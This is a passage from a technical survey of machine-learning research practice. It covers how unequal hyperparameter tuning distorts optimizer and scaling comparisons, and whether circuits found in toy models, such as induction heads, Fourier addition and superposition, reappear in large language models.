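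The most direct test is to run the estimator on a case with a known answer. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points to networks designed so that their inputs can always be recovered from their activations. These networks cannot lose information, so an estimator that shows compression in them is measuring something else. For language models, researchers could randomly reassign the contexts among the vectors. The true information about the context would be close to zero, and any information the estimator still measured would come from the small number of examples per context.

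Schaeffer and colleagues ran this kind of test in reverse, trying to create a sudden ability where nobody had reported one. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. Under that rule, the smaller networks could not reconstruct photographs, and the ability appeared suddenly in the larger ones.

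## How much of a small-scale gain comes from an untuned baseline?

An accurately measured gain can still mislead if the two methods were not tuned equally well. Researchers who propose a new optimizer or architecture usually search for hyperparameters that suit it, then run the standard method with settings copied from an earlier paper. The gain they measure includes the effect of this extra tuning as well as any advantage of the new method. Several claimed gains over AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, shrank or vanished once researchers tuned AdamW as thoroughly.

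### How tuning effort turns into a speed-up

Let L* be the lowest loss a method can reach with its best settings, and s the extra loss that comes from the settings actually used. The measured gap between an old and a new method is

L_old − L_new = (L*_old − L*_new) + (s_old − s_new)

The L* terms give the difference in merit, and the s terms give the difference in tuning.

Papers on optimizers often report a speed-up instead of a loss. The speed-up is how many times more data or compute the old method needs to match the new method's loss. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large speed-up. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that language-model loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. At that rate, a 2% difference in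 loss corresponds to about 40% in compute, and the speed-up is (L_old/L_new)²⁰.

Suppose the old method can reach a loss of 3.00 and the new one 2.98, and that poorly chosen settings add 0.04 to either.

| Methods tuned | Old method's loss | New method's loss | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3.00 | 2.98 | 1.14 |
| only the new one | 3.04 | 2.98 | 1.49 |
| only the old one | 3.00 | 3.02 | 0.88 |

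A 14% improvement can look like 49% when only the new method is tuned. The new method can also look slower than the old one when a researcher runs it with the old one's settings. Xiao warns that weak baselines can lead researchers to adopt poor ideas, and that too little tuning can lead them to discard good ones. Wrongly discarded methods are harder to spot in the literature because researchers seldom publish methods that seemed to fail.

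### Eleven optimizers, one tuning procedure

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven optimizers, each tuned with the same search. They include AdamW, close variants of it, the lower-memory Lion, and four matrix-based optimizers (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion). AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, whereas a matrix-based optimizer transforms the update to a whole weight matrix at once. The models were Llama-style transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one, two, four or eight times the Chinchilla amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter).

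Wen and colleagues tuned hyperparameters in three phases. In the first, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, and for AdamW it covered eight settings, including learning rate, weight decay, warm-up and batch size. Most settings either mattered little or had the same best value in all six combinations, so the second phase retuned only the others, on six more combinations. In the third, they fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. They also ran a full search for AdamW at that size, with the Chinchilla amount of data, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

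Many earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. In a 100-million-parameter model, tuning only that recipe's learning rate made AdamW train up to twice as fast. Several new optimizers had claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW, which this change alone could match. Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

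Tuning the baseline is not enough if something else in the experiment is wrong. Sophia is another optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up, and its developers did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. Wen and colleagues shuffled the text properly and found no significant advantage for Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

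No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. The matrix-based optimizers were 1.4 times as fast at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at 300 and 520 million, and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the remaining speedup did not raise benchmark scores. After training on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% over ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

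The best matrix-based optimizer also changed with the amount of training data. Muon performed best at up to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, but SOAP and Kron did better at eight times. Comparisons made partway through training were also unreliable, because loss curves could cross while the learning rate decayed.

### Did the lead shrink, or did the tuning?

Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's advantage can hold as models grow, although the results above suggest that it fades. They trained similar models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Muon, SOAP and an older relative called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. This required adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the width of the model, using different rules for different optimizers. With the same values at every size, the advantage disappeared quickly. When they gave Muon the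 rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

Their AdamW baseline was not weak. They scaled its settings with a rule specific to AdamW, and in the larger models, doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never improved on the chosen values for any of the four optimizers.

The disagreement may come from how the earlier study tuned the two optimizers. As models grew, Wen and colleagues adjusted AdamW's weight decay but left Muon's alone, because only Muon's learning rate had appeared sensitive to scale in their small-scale search. But Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's best weight decay is proportional to 1/width. Wen and colleagues also ran the full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. AdamW, the baseline, may therefore have been better tuned than Muon at the size where Muon's lead looked smallest.

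*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this reading. It links the shrinking gains to constant weight decay and proposes an alternative, Hyperball, which drops weight decay for the main weight matrices and keeps the overall size of each matrix and each update fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay, and its lead grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hyperball also finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand.

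Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found different winners in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for which they trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, Muon lost to both leaders: AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned runs used batches of up to about 0.1 million tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million, and reducing noise helps more when batches are small. At 720 million parameters the batch sizes were similar, but Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues had found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million.

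Semenov and colleagues first chose settings on short runs and reused them for longer ones. When they retuned for the longer runs, SOAP and a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all parameters closed much of the gap with AdEMAMix. That version did far better than the original Muon, so researchers could reject Muon just because they tested the original.

### Faster per token or faster per hour

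These speed-ups count training tokens, or the arithmetic in the model itself, and leave out the time the optimizer takes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW by both data and time on a single graphics processor. They trained small image transformers and language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, by 7% and 3% on a measure of average loss over the run. Muon's updates took 56–70% of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW's.

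The cost of Muon depends strongly on scale. For a weight matrix with n rows and n columns, the standard version repeats a calculation five times, and each repetition multiplies three pairs of matrices at a cost of 2n³ operations per pair. That makes 30n³ operations per update. Computing the gradient from a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B operations for the same matrix, so

optimizer cost / gradient cost ≈ 5n/B

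In the larger of the two language models, n was 384 and B was 4,096, which gives a ratio of 0.47. For a model of width 4,096 trained on batches of 25 million tokens, the ratio is below 0.001. The measured slowdown was larger than the formula implies, and Akhtar and colleagues did not isolate the rest of it. They caution against applying their timings to larger models. The formula supports that caution, since it implies that Muon's relative overhead is much higher with small batches than in a large run.

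They also estimated how each optimizer would fare with little tuning, using the 23 configurations they had tried of each. A researcher who ran only one, chosen at random, could expect a result 13.7% worse than the best for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, the gap fell to 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. AdamW can therefore be the sensible choice for someone who cannot run a search, even if Muon is better when both are well tuned.

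### Muon in large runs

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, provides the strongest evidence that Muon's advantage is real. It compared Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models, including one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, trained on 3 trillion tokens. With the same batch size of 25 million tokens, Muon had a lower training loss and fewer sudden spikes. It scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 54.5% for AdamW. The two were level on coding.

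The AdamW run used NVIDIA's existing recipe for that model. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate so that its updates would be about as large as AdamW's, and used the same weight decay for both. Since Muon performed better even with settings based on AdamW's, unequal tuning is unlikely to explain its lead in this run.

Other parts of the study are less clear-cut. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. With Muon it averaged 63.5% on coding, against 59.0% with AdamW, but 80.8% on mathematics, against 84.0%. The Muon run also used twice the AdamW run's batch size and, unlike the AdamW run, increased it gradually at the start. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW gets worse as batches grow while Muon holds up. They adjusted the learning rate for larger batches by a general rule instead of searching again, so better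 settings might recover some of the performance AdamW lost.

Developers have since adopted Muon for some of the largest models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among them, and reports that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This adoption shows that Muon works at frontier scale, but a developer would have to train a second model of the same size with AdamW to find out how much faster Muon is.

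A lower pretraining loss also may not produce a better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. Larger models reached this reversal at fewer tokens per parameter. To explain it, the researchers propose treating fine-tuning as a disturbance to the model's output scores. A model withstands the disturbance better if the correct token's score is far above the others, relative to how widely the others are spread. The ratio of that lead to the spread was larger for Muon's models when pretraining data was limited, and for AdamW's when it was plentiful. The reversal matters for assistants because developers pretrain them on a great deal of data and then fine-tune them.

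### Architectures, lottery tickets and a recall task

In 2021 Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the transformer in one codebase, on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, such as a different activation function, or had been developed in the same codebase. The researchers kept the hyperparameters fixed across the modifications, reasoning that a useful change should work without special tuning. This guards against a weak baseline, but some modifications may have failed only because the settings suited the original transformer. The survey therefore shows that the gains rarely survived a change of implementation, but it can't establish how many of them were never real.

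In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for at most as many steps. To find one, they trained the full network, pruned it by removing the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. The same subnetwork did worse with fresh random weights, which suggested that the original starting values mattered.

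In a paper at the same 2019 conference, Zhuang Liu and colleagues made this comparison on image networks with different learning rates. The original starting values beat fresh random ones at a small learning rate, but not at the larger rate that gave the best accuracy. A plausible reason is that a small learning rate keeps the weights closer to where they started, so the starting values matter more. Frankle and colleagues later recovered winning tickets in larger image networks by resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values.

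The hypothesis therefore survived in a weaker form. Jeffares and van der Schaar think there is good evidence that such subnetworks exist, but note that the procedure for finding them is highly sensitive to hyperparameters and requires training the full network first. They quote Frankle as saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research lottery tickets.

Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons of architectures on synthetic tasks. In associative recall, a model reads a list of paired symbols and must later produce the partner of a given symbol. Researchers use the task because performance on it correlates with performance on language. Modern recurrent models, which compress what they have read into a summary of fixed size, had often done poorly on it. In 2025 Okpekpe and Orvieto showed that these models are far more sensitive to the learning rate than transformers are, so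 a coarse search can miss the narrow range in which they learn the task. Tuning the rate more finely changed how the recurrent models ranked and showed that optimization had caused some of the failures that looked like limits of an architecture.

### Why two scaling studies gave different advice

Unequal tuning can distort results even when a study tests only one method. If the training recipe suits large models better than small ones, the trend across sizes will be wrong. This is part of why Kaplan and colleagues (2020) favoured larger models much more strongly than Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) did. The best model size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.73 in the earlier study and 0.5 in the later one.

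In 2024 Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 result on two datasets, then removed its causes one at a time. One cause was that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the last layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, that layer accounts for most of the compute in a tiny model but very little in a big one.

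| Model | Without the last layer | With the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 256 | 3.1 million | 16.0 million |
| 32 layers, width 4,096 | 6.44 billion | 6.65 billion |
| Growth | 2,048 times | 415 times |

Leaving out the last layer makes the same increase in size look about five times as large, which raises the exponent for model size.

Another cause was the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted 3,000 steps for every model. That is a small part of a long run, but it takes up much of the short run that suits a small model on a small compute budget. The small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did. At a fixed budget, training on more data means using a smaller model, so the best model size looked too small at low budgets and seemed to grow too steeply as the budget increased.

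Porian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, the batch size and one of AdamW's running averages for each model size, whereas the earlier study used the same settings for all sizes. After all three corrections, their results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the 2020 runs went wrong because the learning-rate decay did not match the length of training. Porian and colleagues found that matching the two was not essential, so the mismatch, though real, does not explain why the two studies gave different advice.

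### When the ranking reverses with size

A crossover is a scale at which the ranking of two methods reverses. Xiao gives three examples from language models, two of which come from settings that worked well for small models but poorly for larger ones.

The simplest example compares two rules for setting the learning rate. One uses 2/1024 for every model, and the other uses 2/D, where D is the model's width. The rules give the same rate at a width of 1,024, but at the largest width, 6,144, the constant rate is six times the 2/D rate. All the models had six layers and trained for 200,000 steps. Up to a width of 1,024, the two rules gave almost the same loss, with the constant rate perhaps slightly better. Beyond that width, the 2/D rule gave a lower loss, and the gap grew as the models got wider.

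Xiao nearly mistook this problem for one of instability alone. With the constant rate, training became unstable at a width of 3,072. QK-Norm, which normalizes some of the quantities inside the attention heads, removed the instability and improved the larger models. But the 2/D rule was still better with QK-Norm in place, because the constant learning rate was too high and had also done damage that didn't show up as instability.

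In the weight-decay example, Xiao compared a constant weight decay of 0.000566 per step, the best value found at a width of 512, with a decay proportional to 1/D, where D is the width. The constant version used maximal update parametrization, and the other used the 2/D learning rate. The constant version was better in small models and worse in large ones. Without any gradients, the constant decay would halve the weights in about 1,200 steps at every width, while the 1/D decay would take about 1,800 steps at a width of 512 and 14,000 at 4,096. Larger models also trained for more steps, because the amount of data grew with their size. In the large models, the weights stayed much smaller under constant decay than under 1/D decay, which fits the explanation that the constant decay had become too strong.

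The crossover in the last example was the hardest to foresee, and Xiao could not explain it. The new recipe divided each gradient by its typical size before passing it to AdamW, used a different activation function with wider feed-forward layers, and quadrupled the weight decay. In small models, this combination lowered the loss and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate. But the standard recipe overtook it at 200–300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations).

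Xiao fitted a scaling law to five models of each kind, using at most 40 exaflops of compute, but the fitted curves crossed in the wrong place, at 4,000–5,000 exaflops. Each curve followed the general trend of its models reasonably well. However, when two curves are almost parallel, a slight error in either one moves their crossing point a long way. If the gap between them closes by 0.01 for every tenfold increase in compute, an error of 0.0125 in the gap can move the crossing from 250 exaflops to about 4,400.

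Poor tuning could be the cause here as well. Xiao had searched for a learning-rate formula for the standard recipe, and says normalized gradients might need a different one. The stronger weight decay could also be the cause, given what happened in the weight-decay example. Or normalizing gradients may harm large models whatever the settings. Because the recipe changed several things at once, we can't tell from the crossover which of them caused it. Finding out would require training models beyond 300 exaflops with each change made separately and the learning rate retuned each time.

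## Which structures found in toy models also appear in large ones?

Stability limits, grokking, compression and speed-ups all changed when researchers altered the training, the measurement or the baseline. The structures a network learns may be less sensitive to such changes. If a task has only a few good solutions, networks of any size may learn the same one. Researchers could then work out the solution in a small network and look for it in a large one. They have tried this with attention heads that continue repeated text, a method of adding numbers on a circle, and the storage of many concepts in few dimensions. In each case, they found a recognizable form of the structure in models with billions of parameters, but it differed from the toy version.

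### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given the sequence "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of B records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with these records, puts most of its attention on the position of B and copies B into the prediction.

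An induction head's rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers at Anthropic found it in 2021 in two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot implement it, because an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer.

Researchers look for induction heads in other models by using repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition helps prediction. For example, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses 50 random tokens repeated once. It scores each head by how much attention it pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first.

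*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. It proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in a passage to predict what follows. The paper measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this fall grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A fall of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

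Induction heads formed in the same window, and the models' predictions changed accordingly. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could match on the previous token without help from another layer. With this change, in-context learning improved in one-layer models, and the improvement came earlier in training in deeper models. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

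The evidence for the largest models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints per training run. They acknowledged that these models might have learned a general ability to combine heads across layers at that point, which would have produced induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. They also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One head that passed the random-token test also matched words between English, French and German.

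*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later supplied some of the missing evidence by disabling induction heads in language models. On synthetic sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads clearly matter in these models, though predicting synthetic sequences is close to the copying task that defines those heads.

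The wider role of induction heads held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on few-shot learning, in which the model gets ten solved examples of a task and then answers a new question. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted a head's average output from correct examples, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

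Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but a head that scores high as one tends to score fairly high as the other. Removing induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

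Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt measured it as the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The 2022 result was about that loss difference, but many readers had taken it as an explanation of few-shot learning.

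The toy circuit may still matter as a stage in training. Across seven models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Suppressing induction heads during training would test this.

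### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, so going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder. If a full turn has 113 steps, each step is about 3.19°. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 modulo 113. On the circle, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which points in the same direction as 41.4°, the angle for 13.

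The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. It combines them by multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle per step. A similar formula gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle is not enough in practice, because 14 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 13's score of 1. The network uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as long. If the five cosines have equal weight, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores −1.97. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

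If a language model adds in a similar way, its representation of a number should be a sum of a few regular waves. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, would show them as a few tall peaks.

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers trained on the same task learn a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the rotation method the Clock, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes both. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying them. For 55 and 71, the midpoint lies in the direction of 200.7°, and doubling that angle gives 401.4° again. The method works poorly when the two points are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and has no clear direction. Both algorithms need numbers arranged on circles, so finding the circles in a large model does not show which algorithm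 it uses.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such waves in GPT-2-XL. They had fine-tuned this 1.5-billion-parameter model to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it can identify the last digit of the answer but not its size. For 15 + 93, it gives equal weight to 98, 108 and 118. Longer waves supply a rough size, which is enough to pick out 108.

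Filtering out some of the waves produced the errors this account predicts. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, add numbers up to 99. They described each number's representation as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this, they gave a model a sum, replaced its representation of the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the helix raised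 the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full representation of the new number and 6.13 for the same number of dimensions chosen by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. By the end of the prompt, the model also represented the answer as a helix.

| | One-layer transformer | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | addition modulo 113 | sums of numbers up to 260 | sums of numbers up to 99 |
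| Periods of the main short waves | 2.2, 2.7, 2.8, 3.2 and 8.1 | 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| How it represents size | not needed | long waves | a line and a wave of period 100 |
| Where most of the calculation happens | attention and feed-forward layers | last digit mainly in attention layers, size in feed-forward layers | feed-forward layers |

Only part of the toy circuit carried over. The periods in the language models fit decimal numbers, whereas those in the toy network are arbitrary. Because the modulus, 113, is prime, multiplying every number by a constant can turn any frequency into any other, so none suits the task better. The two language-model studies also differ on what the attention layers do. Zhou and colleagues found that they compute much of the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they mainly move the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning,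 the choice of model or the method of analysis could explain the difference.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three of their models use the Clock algorithm, because the models represent the answer as a helix. The helix shows the form of the result but not the steps that produced it. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues examined the same three models and instead attributed their arithmetic to many heuristics in individual neurons. Both accounts could be partly true if the neurons that apply these heuristics jointly produce the helix.

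### Many features in few dimensions

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model probably needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how this can arise. They trained a small network to compress a list of n features, x, into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then to recover the list:

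x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of adjustable constants. The loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with some probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The smallest case, with two equally important features and only one hidden number, shows why sparsity matters. The network could keep one feature and always guess the average for the other, or it could store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. With the second option, ReLU sets the unwanted negative output to zero, so the network recovers both features perfectly unless they are active at the same time. If each feature is active with probability p, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for keeping one and p²/3 for storing both, so storing both is better when p is small.

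| Probability that a feature is active | Loss from keeping one feature | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when each feature is active less than four-sevenths of the time. Without ReLU, sharing would have a loss of 2p/3, which is always higher than the loss from keeping one feature.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same progression in a network with five features and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

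Superposition predicts that single neurons in a language model will respond to unrelated concepts, because the features don't line up with the neurons. It also predicts that a much larger set of directions will each correspond to one concept. Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations h and rebuilds them from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, D, by minimizing

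‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where z lists how strongly each direction is present. The λ term pushes most of these strengths to zero.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. About two-thirds of the 34 million directions in their largest dictionary were never active in the text they sampled. Many of the others matched recognizable concepts. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that direction, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. But the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

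*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights, and automated ratings of the resulting features were similar to those for trained models. If amplifying a feature changes the model's behaviour, that is better evidence that the direction is real, but it doesn't show that the model has more such directions than dimensions, as superposition requires.

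Some features also span more than one direction. The number helix needs several dimensions, and other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The toy model leaves out structures like these because it assumes separate features that each have a single strength.

Another test uses superposition to predict the scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore varied how strongly features overlapped in a version of the toy model. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss came from the features it left out, so how the loss fell with size depended on how common those features were. When the network stored nearly everything with overlap, the loss came from interference and was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, for many distributions of features. Interference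 scales this way because the squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m.

Four families of open language models showed heavy overlap, and the part of their loss that depends on width fell with an exponent of about 0.9, close to the predicted 1. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as the number of parameters to the power of −0.35. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of width, which gives a similar width exponent of 1.04. If depth is fixed, the number of parameters grows as the square of width and the exponent is 0.70, so the agreement depends on how a model family grows. Larger models are also deeper, and some of the improvement may come from depth instead of reduced interference.

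### Do shared tasks explain the match?

The usual explanation for these matches is that the task, the statistics of the data and the architecture determine the structure, and that small and large models share all three. Simon and colleagues list behaviour shared across different systems as one of five lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible. Experiments that changed one factor at a time support the usual explanation for induction heads and superposition, but complicate it for addition.

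Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so any language model can predict better by copying what followed the earlier occurrence. The architecture determines whether a model can do this, as the modified one-layer transformers showed, but not which method it uses. Olsson and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 also has another kind of induction circuit, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Their own models could not use this method because they handled position differently.

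Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proposed a theory of how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length, so it would take about four times as long to appear if the context were doubled. Researchers could test that prediction in ordinary language models.

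For addition, the same task and architecture were not enough to produce the short waves. Zhou and colleagues found none when they trained GPT-2-XL on their addition problems from random weights. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 54% when trained from random weights. When they gave it the pretrained model's initial representations of tokens and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

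The waves therefore came from pretraining on text. A plausible reason is that text uses decimal numbers in ways that reveal their last digits, such as round prices and even numbers, while the addition problems presented each number as an unrelated symbol. The toy network's task wraps around at 113 and the last digit of a decimal number wraps around at 10, so the toy network and the language models learned from similar periodic structures. Doing addition was not enough to predict the waves, because GPT-2-XL trained from scratch did not develop them.

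Superposition depends on there being more useful features than dimensions and on most of those features being inactive at any moment. Both conditions are plausible for text, since most concepts do not occur in most sentences. Sparse autoencoders cannot independently confirm that most features are inactive, because their training penalty forces that result.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which different models learn similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which they also learn similar internal representations. They see good support for weak universality, but recent studies have questioned the similarity measures behind much of the evidence for strong universality. The two addition algorithms and GPT-2's alternative induction circuit suggest that even weak universality has exceptions. Yin and Steinhardt add that a mechanism can exist in models of every size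 and still become less important as they grow. A researcher can therefore use a toy circuit to decide what to look for in a large model, but has to measure the circuit's form and importance there.

### Do researchers find what they look for?

Researchers looked for induction heads, circles and sparse features in large models because they knew them from small ones. A model with billions of parameters contains so many components that some will probably resemble almost any known circuit. Failed searches are also harder to publish. If researchers looked for 20 toy circuits and reported only the three they found, the published success rate would be 100%, even though the true rate was 15%.

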